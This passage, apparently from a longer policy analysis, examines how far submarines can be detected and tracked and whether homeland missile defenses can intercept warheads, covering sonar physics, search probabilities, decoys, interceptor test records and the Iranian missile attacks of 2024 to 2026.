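An attacker that destroyed every silo and mobile launcher would still face the submarines at sea. Radio and radar waves barely penetrate seawater, so navies mostly look for submarines by listening. The attacker would have to detect every submarine, distinguish each one from whales and freighters, and track them all at once until the strike, which could be months away.

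### How sonar picks out a submarine

A nuclear submarine's pumps, turbines and propeller make noise, which passive sonar detects with an array of underwater microphones. Its range depends on how loud the submarine is, how much the sound weakens on the way, how noisy the sea is, and how well the array can concentrate on one direction (the array gain). Engineers measure all four in decibels, a scale on which every 10 decibels is a factor of ten in power, so they can add and subtract them:

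signal above noise = submarine's loudness − loss over distance − background noise + array gain

If sound spreads evenly in all directions, it loses 20 × log₁₀(distance in meters) decibels, or about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles. Suppose a submarine radiates 130 decibels, the background noise is 70, the array gain is 20, and the operators need a signal at least as strong as the remaining noise. They can then detect the submarine up to 10 kilometers away, where its sound has lost 80 decibels. Making the submarine 20 decibels quieter cuts that range to 1 kilometer.

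A noisier sea also shortens the range at which a submarine can be detected. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, reports that background noise in the deep South China Sea can vary by a factor of 100, or 20 decibels, between winter and summer. In the Barents Sea, where Russian missile submarines patrol, noise has been rising by about 10 decibels a decade as shipping increases. A 10-decibel rise would cut the range in the example from 10 kilometers to about three.

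Better signal processing can recover some of this loss. Doubling an array's length gains about 3 decibels, and doubling the listening time gains about 1.5 if the submarine makes random noise rather than a steady tone. Recovering 20 decibels would take an array 100 times as long or 10,000 times as much listening. The ocean limits the gains well before that, because sound arrives by several changing paths and the signals at the two ends of a very long array stop matching. Software can make nearly full use of what an array receives, but it can't restore a signal that the water has scrambled. Stefanick concludes that processing generally can't make up for quieter submarines and noisier seas, and that passive detection ranges appear to be shrinking for all submarines.

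### The Cold War record

The United States once tracked Soviet missile submarines well. The Yankee class, which began patrolling off American coasts in the late 1960s, carried missiles with a range of only about 2,400 kilometers, so it had to cross the Atlantic or Pacific to threaten most American cities. On the way it passed SOSUS, a chain of American listening arrays on the seabed, some of them near the narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. *Open Source Document That Discusses Soviet Knowledge of SOSUS*, posted by IUSSCAA, an association of people who ran the arrays, says that after SOSUS detected a submarine, an aircraft usually flew to the area to fix its position and course. The aircraft could pass this information to surface ships or attack submarines, which hunt other vessels.

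In 1969 one such attack submarine, USS *Lapon*, followed a Yankee for more than six weeks. According to the blog post *Shadowing Soviet subs during the cold war* (2015), American submarines later trailed nearly every Yankee that came within range of the United States. Stefanick quotes Admiral David Jeremiah, a former commander of the Pacific Fleet, who recalled that the Navy could do "a body count" of Soviet missile submarines and had an attack submarine following those at sea.

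Long and Green (2015), in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike*, argue that American intelligence had important and underappreciated success against both submarines and mobile missiles during and after the Cold War. They conclude that second-strike forces have been far more vulnerable than most analysts admit. Ross (2015), in *Article Review 41*, calls their article a "ringing challenge" to the conventional wisdom. Their evidence is a good reason not to treat submarines as inherently invulnerable. But the evidence on submarines comes from peacetime trailing, and the United States never had to show that it could sink every Soviet submarine within minutes.

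The American advantage relied on three conditions that had disappeared by the late 1980s: Soviet submarines were noisy, they patrolled in open seas, and their crews didn't know how often they were being followed. From the 1970s, newer Delta-class submarines carried missiles that could reach the United States from waters near Russia, so they no longer had to pass the arrays. John Walker, an American sailor who spied for Moscow from the late 1960s until 1985, helped the Soviets learn how exposed their submarines were. Admiral James Watkins, the US Navy's chief, expected the Soviet Union to keep its missile submarines under the Arctic ice (U.S. Naval Institute, 1985).

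Cote (2000) finds in *The Third Battle*, a history of the contest, that the American edge stayed largely intact until the mid-1980s, when the first truly quiet Soviet nuclear submarines went to sea. The Federation of American Scientists (1986) called Soviet quieting probably the most important development in the naval balance. Pimpale's claim that the United States could track almost all Soviet missile submarines in the 1980s therefore describes an advantage that was already ending. The American fleet has also shrunk, from 96 attack submarines in 1985 to 50 in 2022.

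### Seabed arrays and active sonar

A fixed array on the seabed is the best passive sonar because it can be very long and is far from any ship's engine noise. Stefanick reproduces Chinese researchers' estimates of how far away American systems could detect Chinese submarines in the Miyako Strait, the main passage from the East China Sea to the Pacific.

| Listening system | Range against a slow submarine | Range against a fast submarine |
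|---|---|---|
| Large seabed array | 5–63 km | 50–90 km |
| Array towed by a ship | 1–6 km | 3–49 km |

The strait is about 250 kilometers wide. If each seabed array can hear a slow submarine 30 kilometers away, five arrays could cover it, but if the range is only five kilometers, it would take 25. Covering 10 million square kilometers of open ocean, without overlap, would take about 3,500 arrays at the longer range and 127,000 at the shorter one. Software that combined data from neighboring arrays could track a submarine that each one heard only faintly, but not one that stayed out of range. The submarine's owner could also jam the arrays or cut their cables.

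Active sonar sends out a pulse of sound and detects the echo, so quieter machinery does not protect a submarine from it. A 10-kilohertz sonar has a range of 3.5 to 5 kilometers in the Yellow Sea, according to a Chinese study that Stefanick cites. Pulses below about 500 hertz lose much less energy to the water and can travel much farther. Navies keep the range of low-frequency active sonar against modern submarines secret, so outsiders can judge it less well than any other acoustic method.

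Active sonar's main weakness is that the pulse has to travel out and back. If sound spreads evenly, the echo's strength falls with the fourth power of distance, so doubling the range takes 16 times the power. The submarine hears the pulse after a one-way trip, usually long before the sonar can detect the echo, and can turn away. Hull coatings also absorb some of the sound. A louder pulse doesn't always help, because it also produces louder echoes from the seabed and the surface, though processing can separate a moving submarine from some of that clutter.

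### Wakes, lasers and magnetic fields

The other proposals are meant to avoid the limits of detecting submarines by sound. A moving submarine leaves turbulence and internal waves that can spread upward and change the pattern of ripples on the surface. Synthetic aperture radar, the satellite radar also proposed for finding mobile launchers, can sometimes detect these changes. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) proposes a large constellation of these radar satellites to watch the oceans almost continuously.

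American and Soviet scientists worked on this method from the 1970s. Stefanick cites a 2017 simulation by Chinese researchers, which found that a radar could identify a wake under the right conditions, but was much less likely to if the submarine was slow or deep, the wind was strong, or the radar was far away relative to its speed. Missile submarines on patrol are slow and deep. Software could learn to recognize faint wakes and compare many images, but it could not detect a wake that never reached the surface or that waves had erased. Stefanick finds no evidence that any radar satellite can reliably detect submarines in these conditions without many false alarms.

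Pimpale would add satellites with blue-green lasers, the color that seawater absorbs least. These could detect even a stationary submarine, and he gives a maximum depth of 200 meters. Depth severely limits detection because the light fades on the way down and again on the way up. If clear ocean water lets 97 percent of the light through each meter, about 0.2 percent survives the round trip to 100 meters. About five parts in a million survive the round trip to 200 meters, more than 400 times less. In murky coastal water that passes 90 percent per meter, less than a billionth would survive the round trip to 100 meters. The US Navy says its submarines can dive below 240 meters.

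Stefanick estimates that a satellite would need a laser of about two kilowatts, firing about 2,000 pulses a second, to hit a submarine three times as it passed overhead. Cheaper satellites would make this affordable, but clouds would still block the laser light, and they cover 50 to 80 percent of the sky over the Taiwan Strait, depending on the season. Pimpale accepts that the method needs clear weather, but even a few cloudy hours would interrupt the tracking.

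Magnetic sensors detect the distortion that a steel hull causes in the earth's magnetic field, typically from about one kilometer away. The distortion weakens with the cube of distance, so the six-kilometer range that some advocates claim for new quantum sensors would require a sensor about 216 times as sensitive. Processing can subtract the natural magnetic background, but the signal is tiny at long range, and a decoy could imitate it. An aircraft flying at 400 kilometers an hour with a one-kilometer range would need 3,750 hours to sweep three million square kilometers once. With a six-kilometer range it would need 625 hours, much of it inside the rival's air defenses.

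### Trailing submarines with drones

Trailing a submarine from port avoids having to search for it. Pimpale considers underwater drones the only way to keep track of submarines once satellites have found them, and expects AI to solve the problem of operating the drones without a crew. The Center for Maritime Strategy's *Unmanned Vessels Threaten to Undermine the Sea-Based Deterrent* warns that policymakers must prepare for a day when drones leave American missile submarines exposed.

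Better software would help a drone navigate, avoid fishing nets and decide what to follow, but its energy supply would remain a problem. Stefanick cites a Chinese study of a large drone with an improved power system, which could travel 560 kilometers at 19 kilometers an hour or 2,780 kilometers at about nine. It could therefore trail a submarine for 29 hours at the higher speed or 12 days at the lower one, while American missile submarines typically patrol for more than two months. Passive sonar also gives only the direction of a sound, so a single drone has to maneuver to work out the distance, and to do that it must go faster than the submarine without being heard. A nuclear reactor would solve the energy problem, but Stefanick expects a drone with one to cost nearly as much as an attack submarine.

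Several drones could trail a submarine in relay. Stefanick assumes that each can signal to a replacement up to 10 kilometers away and that no one can predict the submarine's route. Then 100,000 drones would have to wait at 10-kilometer intervals across 10 million square kilometers of ocean, with others in transit or repair. If a drone could instead raise an antenna and call a replacement from 100 kilometers away, 1,000 might be enough, and a rich country could afford that many. But the replacement would use up much of its energy getting there, and each radio signal would risk revealing that the submarine was being trailed.

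The attacker might also attach a transmitter to the submarine's hull. The owner could detect any signal strong enough for the attacker to detect, and it can inspect its hulls in port.

### Finding every submarine at once

Stefanick gives the attacker generous assumptions in his example of a wartime search. Five missile submarines are hiding in three million square kilometers, roughly the size of Russia's or China's protected waters. Ten American attack submarines search at 10 kilometers an hour and detect anything within 10 kilometers, with no false alarms and no opposition. They also know which fifth of the area each missile submarine is in, so two attack submarines search each fifth.

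If the missile submarines stayed still, a complete sweep would take 63 days. Because they move, they can slip into areas the hunters have already searched, and it takes about 180 days to have a 95 percent chance of finding any given submarine. The chance of finding all five is about 10 percent after 60 days and 77 percent after 180. American submarines patrol areas at least ten times larger.

The chances of finding each submarine multiply, however the attacker searches. If the attacker has a 90 percent chance of finding each of ten submarines, the chance of finding all ten is only about 35 percent.

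| Chance of finding each submarine | Chance of finding all ten | Average number missed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 1 |
| 95% | 60% | 0.5 |
| 99% | 90% | 0.1 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 0.01 |

An attacker that can choose when to strike can wait until it is in contact with every submarine at once. If it is in contact with each of ten submarines 90 percent of the time, and the gaps are independent, it will be in contact with all ten about a third of the time. But it must know how many submarines are at sea, be sure that all ten contacts are real, and sink all ten before they can fire. If it has a 95 percent chance of sinking each one, it has only a 60 percent chance of sinking them all.

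### How false alarms grow with area

Searching a large ocean with a sensor means deciding millions of times whether a patch of water contains a submarine. Operators set a threshold for how strong a reading must be to count as a possible submarine. Suppose a satellite checks the ocean in patches of one square kilometer, and the random noise in its readings follows a bell curve. The table gives the results for a weak signal, three standard deviations above the average noise, and a strong one, six above.

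| Threshold, in standard deviations | Weak submarine signal detected | Strong submarine signal detected | False alarms per sweep of 3 million km² | False alarms per sweep of 30 million km² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 99.9% | 4,050 | 40,500 |
| 4.75 | 4% | 89% | 3 | 30 |
| 5.2 | 1.4% | 79% | 0.3 | 3 |

Searching ten times the area produces ten times as many false alarms at any threshold. To get back to three false alarms per sweep, the operators would have to raise the threshold from 4.75 to 5.2. Their chance of detecting a strong signal would fall from 89 to 79 percent, and their chance of detecting all ten submarines in one sweep would fall from 33 to 9 percent.

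Better processing could help a great deal if it turned weak signals into strong ones. Comparing several sweeps would also remove many random alarms, because a real submarine moves in a plausible line. But whales, wrecks and decoys can show up in sweep after sweep, and software can join unrelated alarms into a track that looks like a submarine's. Stefanick notes that once false alarms become dense enough, a tracking program can lose its targets even with unlimited computing power.

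### Protected home waters and decoys

Russia and China keep their missile submarines mostly in seas near their own coasts, which naval analysts call bastions. Russia probably uses the Barents and Kara Seas and the Sea of Okhotsk, and China the South China and Yellow Seas. Bastions give an attacker a smaller area to search, but the owner can defend them with aircraft, mines, seabed sensors and active sonar. Stefanick uses the Cold War term "delousing" for removing a trailing submarine. The missile submarine can lead its pursuer past a friendly sensor, even without knowing it is being followed.

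The hunter must therefore find the missile submarine before the defender finds the hunter. If the hunter's search would take 60 days on average and the defender's would take 20, the defender finds the hunter first three times out of four. Adding sensors improves the defender's odds.

Decoys slow the hunter further. Russia's Rubin design bureau advertises an underwater drone called Surrogat that can imitate a submarine and has a range of 1,400 kilometers. Outsiders can't confirm that it works, but a simple decoy needs only a loudspeaker and a recording of a real submarine. In shallow water it is also harder to tell a decoy from a submarine at a distance, because the high-frequency details of the sound fade first. If a hunter meets a decoy after every ten hours of searching and needs ten hours to check it, the search takes twice as long.

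Carnegie Endowment's *Tides of Change* (2018) argues that China must commit substantial conventional forces to guarding its missile submarines. But hunting the missile submarines would occupy attack submarines that the United States would also need elsewhere in a war over Taiwan.

### Smaller fleets

Britain keeps one missile submarine at sea and France at least one. When a country has only one out, an attacker with a 90 percent chance of finding it has a 90 percent chance of finding that country's whole force at sea. Each country therefore relies on that submarine being very hard to find. In 2009 the British submarine HMS *Vanguard* and the French submarine *Le Triomphant* collided in the Atlantic, which suggests how close two quiet submarines can come without detecting each other. Missile submarines are more exposed near their home ports, where an attacker knows they must pass. In a crisis,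 either country could try to send out a second submarine, which would make the attacker's task harder.

China's boats are noisier. The US Office of Naval Intelligence indicated in 2009 that the Jin class, which China still uses, was easier to detect than Russia's Akula attack submarines, though Chinese sources say later versions are quieter. The Strategist's *China's deep difficulty* also cites the shallow, constricted waters around Southeast Asia and the skill of American and Japanese submarine hunters. But James Fanell, a retired US Navy intelligence officer, told Congress in 2018 that the Navy could not count on finding Chinese missile submarines once a crisis had begun, and he wanted it to follow each one from port.

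The range of India's submarine missiles limits where its boats can hide. Within the Indian Ocean, the K-4, which has a range of 3,500 kilometers, can reach Beijing only from the northern end of the Bay of Bengal. If a rival struck in peacetime, either India or China might have no missile submarines at sea.

### Forecasts of a transparent ocean

Some analysts expect technology to expose submarines everywhere. *Transparent Oceans?*, a report from Australia's National Security College, warns in its subtitle that the task of avoiding detection "may be insuperable." *The Standstill Conundrum* warns that new sensors and big-data analysis may expose both submarines and mobile missiles, leaving states unable to guarantee retaliation. But an earlier report in the same series as *Transparent Oceans?*, by the naval historian Norman Friedman, concluded that missile submarines would probably become less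 vulnerable.

The two most recent scholarly studies reach more skeptical conclusions. Stefanick expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years. Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, examined quantum sensors, AI, satellites and advanced acoustics, and found that only AI-enhanced processing of passive sonar offers a real, though incremental, improvement in detection. He sees no meaningful near-term threat to submarine forces that are survivable today. This conclusion does not cover noisy or rarely deployed fleets, which may already be vulnerable.

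Stefanick expects AI to help the defender at least as much as the hunter. Neural networks can classify sounds better than older methods when they have enough training data, but published versions still perform worse as the signal weakens relative to the noise. The owner of a bastion has better training data because it can continuously record sound in its own waters and knows where its submarines are. Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, told 80,000 Hours that a hunter would also have to place many of its sensors in contested waters, where the rival could sabotage them.

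Pimpale, who disagrees with Winter-Levy about AI and deterrence more broadly, bases his argument mainly on cost. He expects AI to make satellites and drones so cheap by the mid-2030s that an attacker could build huge numbers of them before its rival adapted. This challenges part of Stefanick's case, which assumes that both sides' sensors improve at about the same pace, because a large lead in AI could let one side's sensors improve much faster. Mass production could also overcome the shortage of drones and the gaps between satellite passes, but it would help much less with clouds, the fading of light with depth, or wakes that never reach the surface.

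## Checking whether warheads can be intercepted in space or on re-entry

Any missile that survives the first strike, whether on a submarine, on a truck or in a silo, can release warheads that spend most of their flight coasting through space. The United States has worked on intercepting them there for decades, and its record is the best public evidence of what a defender can do. U.S. interceptors can hit a target when their sensors have identified it. Nobody has shown that the sensors can distinguish a warhead from decoys designed by a competent rival.

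### The steps of a midcourse interception

The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) describes what would happen if North Korea fired a missile at the United States. Radars in Japan and infrared satellites detect the launch within about a minute. Once the engines stop, the warhead, any decoys, the spent final stage and other debris drift together as a "threat cloud". Large radars in Alaska, California and elsewhere track the cloud, and the United States fires interceptors toward the point where computers predict it will be.

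The defender must then decide which object is the warhead, a step called discrimination. Two radars with greater precision, one on a floating platform in the Pacific and one in Alaska, would help. The interceptor releases a kill vehicle about 1.4 meters long, which scans the cloud with an infrared sensor, compares the readings with a stored description of the warhead, and steers into the object it has selected. It carries no explosive because the collision alone is violent enough to destroy a warhead.

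The kill vehicle's sensor detects the objects for only about the last minute before impact. They appear as points of light until the last few seconds, when it is too late to switch targets, so the kill vehicle has to select one before it can make out their shapes. If it identified its target as a balloon three seconds before impact, and the real warhead was a kilometer to the side, it would have to accelerate sideways at about 23 times gravity for all three seconds to reach the warhead.

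After an intercept attempt, radar and 22 small infrared sensors on commercial satellites look for signs of a hit. The sensors detect the flash of a collision, but the panel doubts they could tell a destroyed warhead from a destroyed piece of rocket. This makes it hard to save interceptors by firing again only after a miss, a tactic that has never been tested with the current system.

### Why decoys work in a vacuum

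Air slows an object in proportion to its area divided by its mass. A balloon the size of a warhead but with a hundredth of its mass therefore slows 100 times as fast in the atmosphere, and radar can easily detect it falling behind. In space there is almost no air, so the balloon and the warhead follow the same path at the same speed for 20 minutes or more.

A rival can use this in several ways. It can make balloons of aluminized plastic that look like a warhead to radar and infrared sensors. It can also put the warhead inside a balloon and release empty balloons alongside it, which is easier because the balloons only have to look like one another. Or it can give every object a different shape, coating and temperature, so that none matches the stored description. Even without balloons, it can break up the final stage into pieces that reflect radar much as a warhead does. North Korea has shown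 that it can break up a rocket stage in flight.

The panel expects the United States to fire four or five interceptors at each object that might be a warhead. At that rate, the 44 US interceptors could engage eight to 11 objects, so a single missile that released one warhead and ten convincing balloon decoys could use them all up.

Congress requested the fullest earlier review, the National Research Council's *Making Sense of Ballistic Missile Defense* (2012). Its committee accepted that decoys can be light, credible and easy to release, but favored midcourse defense because the long flight allows several shots. According to the American Physical Society, the committee called discrimination, or telling warheads from decoys, the most formidable challenge for midcourse defense and said that no practical system could avoid it. It proposed new interceptors, more high-resolution radars, long observation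 by radar and infrared sensors together, and constant communication with the kill vehicle. Physics Today's *Experts say improvements are needed in US missile defense system* (2012) reports that the committee thought available technology could help interceptors pick out warheads. But the committee found that the Missile Defense Agency (MDA) had canceled its research on countermeasures and, according to Arms Control Today's *Report Critiques U.S. Missile Defense*, it "could not find anyone at MDA" who could explain much of the earlier work.

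Thirteen years later, the American Physical Society panel found that the Pentagon had improved the system incrementally instead of rebuilding it, and had made little progress on distinguishing warheads from other objects. The panel judged US capabilities against North Korea to be low and likely to stay low for 15 years. It did not assess defense against Russia or China, which it expected to be much harder. The committee intended its more hopeful design for small attacks, and nobody has built or tested it.

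A rival could also blind the sensors. A one-megaton explosion at an altitude of 400 kilometers would create a cloud of ionized gas more than 400 kilometers wide, and the long-range tracking radars could not follow objects in or behind it. In Pentagon research from 1963, much thinner and smaller clouds produced average tracking errors of four kilometers. Radars at higher frequencies lose less of their signal in the cloud, but the echoes would still flicker, which makes it harder to tell warheads from decoys. The rival could also attack the radars directly, and the United States has only a few of them.

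### The Ground-based Midcourse Defense system

The Ground-based Midcourse Defense system, which defends the American homeland, has forty interceptors in silos at Fort Greely, Alaska, and four at Vandenberg in California. President Bush wanted them in place by 2004, so the Pentagon exempted the program from its usual rule of testing a weapon before buying it, and deployed most of the interceptors before their design had succeeded in an intercept test.

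Since 1999 the interceptors have destroyed their targets in 11 of 20 tests. They carry three types of kill vehicle with different records, but even if every test had used the same design under the same conditions, the sample is so small that the true kill probability could plausibly lie anywhere between about 32 and 77 percent. Four interceptors fired at one warhead would then have between a 79 and a 99.7 percent chance of destroying it, provided that their failures were independent.

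The conditions also favored the interceptor. Only two tests used targets with the range of an intercontinental missile. Planners timed every successful test so that the kill vehicle's target was brightly lit by the sun against a dark background. No test has involved several missiles at once, and only one has fired more than one interceptor at a target. Some tests included decoys, but these were much brighter or dimmer than the warhead, and engineers had programmed the interceptor to use that difference. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Decoys Used in Missile Defense Intercept Tests, 1999-2018* (2019) concludes that none of the tests through 2018 included realistic decoys.

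In *Missile Defense System*, its assessment for fiscal year 2025, the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E) says the system can defend the United States against "a small number" of missiles with simple countermeasures if all its sensors are working. The office also reports that the tests still lack realistic countermeasures and attack sizes, and that rivals are developing threats faster than the Missile Defense Agency can build targets and models to represent them. The agency stopped funding a full digital simulation of the system in 2024, and the office says it can't fully assess the system's effectiveness without one.

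The present interceptors are nearing the end of their planned 20-year life, according to GAO (2024), Congress's audit office, and their replacement is late. The Pentagon canceled one new kill vehicle in 2019 after its cost had tripled. In 2024 it chose Lockheed Martin to build the Next Generation Interceptor, which is supposed to carry several kill vehicles. GAO called the plan to field it from 2028 optimistic, and by May 2025 the program was about 18 months behind, according to Defense News (2025). The estimated cost is $18 billion for 21 interceptors to deploy and ten to test, or more than half a billion dollars each. *Dome of Delusion* (Moric, 2025) gives the planned number of interceptors as 64.

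Putting several kill vehicles on each interceptor would help with decoys by letting the defender hit more objects. If each of 64 interceptors carried four kill vehicles, the defender could send four at each of 64 objects. A rival could release about that many objects with six or seven missiles, each carrying one warhead and nine balloons.

### The SM-3 test of 2020

The US Navy's SM-3 interceptors can also hit warheads in space. They were designed to intercept shorter-range missiles, but Congress wanted to know whether the newest version, the Block IIA, could hit an intercontinental one. In November 2020 a destroyer northeast of Hawaii fired a Block IIA at a target of intercontinental range and destroyed it.

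The test showed that the interceptor is fast and agile enough in at least some cases, but it showed much less about how the interceptor would perform in a real attack. The ship had to move to a better position first, and the head of the Missile Defense Agency said the kill vehicle had to steer harder than in any earlier test. Moric reports that the crew knew the launch time and path in advance. The War on the Rocks article on missile defense notes that the target was simple and carried no decoys, and it estimates that adapting the SM-3 for homeland defense would take a decade or more.

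The Navy's advantage is that dozens of its ships can carry SM-3 interceptors. But the Missile Defense Agency estimates that one SM-3 site could defend only about a fourteenth of the area that the interceptors in Alaska and California are meant to cover. Ships guarding the American coast would also be unavailable for other missions. And because the SM-3 hits its targets in space, the same balloon decoys would work against it.

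### Why terminal defenses cover small areas

A defender can wait for the atmosphere to strip away lightweight decoys, but then has very little time to intercept the warhead. The American Physical Society panel estimates that the decoys are stripped away only in about the last ten seconds before the warhead explodes. Suppose, to be generous to the defender, that it can identify the warhead with 20 seconds left and has an interceptor that averages 2.5 kilometers a second. The interceptor can travel at most 50 kilometers, so one base protects at most about 7,850 square kilometers. Covering the continental United States, about eight million square kilometers, would take at least 1,000 bases.

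The US Army's main system for intercepting warheads on re-entry, Terminal High Altitude Area Defense (THAAD), can engage them inside the atmosphere or just above it. Intercepting above the atmosphere lets THAAD fire earlier and reach up to 200 kilometers, but any decoys are still traveling with the warhead at that point. The Army has eight THAAD batteries, each with 48 interceptors, according to CBS News' *Ousted general warned of years-long missile defense shortage before Iran war*. No one has tested THAAD against an intercontinental warhead, and plans to do so called for a faster interceptor with twice the range.

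Rivals can make terminal defense harder still by using warheads that maneuver on re-entry. Breaking Defense (2026) explains that the impact point of such a warhead is hard to predict, so the defender may not fire, or its interceptor may miss. Gliding weapons such as Russia's Avangard fly too low for the midcourse interceptors. In 2025 the head of the Missile Defense Agency said the United States' only defense against gliding weapons was the Navy's SM-6, a ship-launched interceptor that engages them in the terminal phase.

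Terminal defense is still useful for protecting a few small sites, such as a command post or a missile field.

### The Iranian missile attacks of 2024 to 2026

Between April 2024 and the summer of 2026, Iran fired more ballistic missiles at defended targets than any state had before. The table lists the largest attacks with useful counts.

| Attack | Ballistic missiles | Share intercepted | What got through |
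|---|---|---|---|
| Israel, April 2024 | About 120, of which about half failed | 60 to 80 percent of the rest | About ten hit air bases and a radar site |
| Israel, June 2025 | 574 | 86 percent, by Israel's count | About 57 hits on populated areas |
| Al Udeid air base, Qatar, June 2025 | 14 | All but one | One hit on a communications facility |
| US forces, Israel and Arab states, 2026 | More than 1,500 intercepted | Over 90 percent, by an early estimate | Extensive damage to bases |

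Interception rates depend heavily on the counting method. The June 2025 figures of 574 missiles and 57 hits come from JINSA (2025), a Washington think tank that supports close US-Israeli military ties. According to Iran International, JINSA credits THAAD and Israel's Arrow interceptors with shooting down 201 of the 574, or 35 percent. The Israeli military's figure is 86 percent, according to the Jerusalem Post. Interceptors from American ships probably explain part of the gap, and the military's rate may leave out missiles that failed or that Israel allowed to fall on open ground.

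The 2026 figure of 1,500 comes from testimony by the American commander in the region, reported in TWZ's *Army Downed More Than 1,400 Iranian Missiles And Drones During Epic Fury*. Fox News attributes the rate of over 90 percent to JINSA. Park's *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories* also describes the interception rates as high but imperfect.

The defenders achieved these rates by using up interceptors that they cannot quickly replace. In 12 days in June 2025, the United States fired more than 150 THAAD interceptors, nearly a quarter of all it had ever bought, according to TWZ's *150 THAAD Ballistic Missile Interceptors Fired By U.S. During Iran's Barrages*. The Center for Strategic and International Studies estimates that the American stock of Patriots fell from about 2,300 before the 2026 war to between 759 and 827 by July 27, and that THAAD interceptors fell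 from 452 to between 234 and 278. *US military has used up nearly 80% of key missile interceptors* (Cohen, Sciutto and Britzky, 2026) cites two unnamed sources who say that nearly 80% of THAAD interceptors have been used. The Pentagon says it has everything it needs.

Bahrain may have used as much as 87 percent of its Patriot missiles, and Israel appears to have let some cluster warheads through to save its better interceptors. The United States plans to raise THAAD production from 96 to 400 interceptors a year, but rebuilding stocks will take at least three years, according to Gulf News' *Trump says the US is 'building more weapons than ever'*.

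These wars are good evidence that interceptors can hit ballistic missiles in combat, in large numbers and over many weeks, which there was reason to doubt after the Patriot's failures in 1991. But little of this evidence applies to an intercontinental attack. Iran's missiles flew about 1,000 kilometers at around three kilometers a second, while an intercontinental warhead travels 10,000 kilometers at more than seven. Many of the interceptions took place inside the atmosphere, where light decoys don't work. Iran also gave advance warning in April 2024, which allowed five countries to prepare their defenses.

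The defense also had to meet a far lower standard than it would against a nuclear attack. Intercepting 60 to 80 percent of the warheads was good enough because the roughly ten that landed on Israeli air bases were conventional and did minimal damage. With a 90 percent chance of intercepting each nuclear warhead, a defense would have only a 12 percent chance of stopping all of 20 warheads. If that rate held against 100 warheads, ten would get through.

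### The case for limited protection

Supporters of homeland missile defense mostly claim less than near-perfect protection. In *Defending America*, Trachtenberg (2025) notes that American policy has mostly aimed to stop attacks by states like North Korea, although he wants the country to go further. Yaffe, a Pentagon official, told the Senate in 2025 that missile defenses are vital for deterrence and for protecting the homeland. The Heritage Foundation (2026), which also wants much stronger defenses, describes the present midcourse defense against Russian and Chinese missiles as "extremely limited."

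The case for interception is strongest for very small attacks. The War on the Rocks article gives rough sizes for several of them. For each one, the next table spreads all 44 existing interceptors as evenly as possible across the warheads, assuming a 55 percent kill probability, independent failures and no decoys.

| Attack | Warheads | Average number that arrive | Chance that none arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
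| One missile launched by accident | 5 | Close to zero | 99% |
| One larger missile launched by accident | 10 | 0.3 | 72% |
| Limited coercive strike by Russia or China | 60 | 36 | None |
| Unauthorized launch by one Russian submarine | 100 | 76 | None |

A president facing a single missile would much rather have the interceptors than not, but even a missile launched by accident would release its decoys. If the five-warhead missile also released 45 convincing balloons, the defender would have fewer interceptors than targets, and on average two or three warheads would get through.

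Limited defenses contribute most to near-perfect damage limitation when a first strike has already destroyed nearly all of a rival's weapons. Moric, a critic of damage limitation, accepts that interceptors might be efficient at "mopping-up" a rival's few surviving missiles, but he thinks a first strike is unlikely to leave so few. In the 1,000-warhead case, an average of 110 warheads survived, and 44 interceptors could not have stopped half of them.

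### Machine learning and discrimination

Better software could greatly reduce the number of interceptors the defender needs. Suppose 20 warheads arrive among 200 convincing decoys. A defender that can't tell them apart and fires four interceptors at each object needs 880. If software recognizes 95 percent of the warheads and rejects 90 percent of the decoys, the defender fires at about 19 warheads and 20 decoys, and needs 156.

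The software would do much less for a leader who cannot accept any warhead getting through. On average it would mistake one of the 20 warheads for a decoy, and the defender would not fire at that one. The chance of recognizing all 20 would be 36 percent. Raising that chance to 90 percent would require recognizing each warhead 99.5 percent of the time.

How well software could tell warheads from decoys depends on what the sensors can measure. A thin balloon cools faster than a heavy warhead when it passes into the earth's shadow, and the two may wobble differently. Machine learning is good at finding such faint patterns, and it could combine radar and infrared data that the present system combines poorly. But the rival can put a small heater in the balloons, change how they spin, or hide the warhead in a balloon of its own. If ten balloons look the same to every sensor and one holds the warhead,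 even the best possible software has only a one-in-ten chance of picking it.

Training the software is also a problem, because it learns from examples and no published test of an American interceptor has included a realistic decoy. American radars can observe rivals' missile tests, and engineers can simulate thousands of possible decoys, which would make the software harder to fool. Still, the American Physical Society panel notes that a state could test warhead-enclosing balloons in ground facilities, where nobody else would see them. If the simulations left out the trick that the rival actually used, every interceptor would make the same mistake, a common-mode failure that firing more interceptors wouldn't fix.

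New kinds of sensor would help more than better analysis of the same data, because they would add information for the software to analyze. The Pentagon is developing a satellite sensor to track and discriminate objects in all phases of flight. An earlier effort to track missiles from low orbit ended in 2013, after the National Research Council committee had found that the satellites would be too far from their targets to help much with discrimination.

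### Directed-energy weapons

Lasers and other directed-energy weapons appeal to missile defenders because they don't use up interceptors. General Michael Guetlein, who leads Golden Dome, has argued for them as a way to cut costs. The Army's missile defense commander, Lieutenant General John Rafferty, has also called for them, saying interceptors alone won't be enough.

Destroying a warhead with a laser is very hard because the beam spreads with distance. An infrared laser with a one-meter mirror would produce a spot about 2.4 meters across at 1,000 kilometers, so even a one-megawatt beam would deliver only about 20 watts per square centimeter. That is about 150 times the intensity of sunlight, but a warhead's heat shield is built to survive the far greater heating of re-entry. A larger mirror or a shorter distance would help, but the weapon would still have to keep its beam on each warhead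 long enough to do damage. According to a War on the Rocks article, such weapons would take decades to develop, if they are feasible at all.

Lasers might be useful sooner for telling warheads from decoys. A beam too weak to harm a warhead might burst a thin balloon decoy, or push it off course far more than it would push a heavy warhead. The Pentagon had a program to track objects and tell them apart using lasers carried on drones, but its 2022 budget request included no money for it.

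## Checking space-based interceptors, from Brilliant Pebbles to Golden Dome

Interception in the boost phase avoids the decoy problem, because the missile hasn't released anything yet. The missile's route doesn't matter either. President Putin has suggested that Russia's new heavy missile, the Sarmat, can reach the United States over the South Pole, which would avoid much of the American radar network. But the missile would still have to launch from a silo field whose location the United States knows.

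Interceptors on ships or on the ground are usually too far from inland silo fields to reach a missile while it is still climbing. A space-based interceptor, a small weapon in low orbit that rams missiles as they climb, passes over those fields but spends nearly all its time elsewhere.

### Why most interceptors are out of reach

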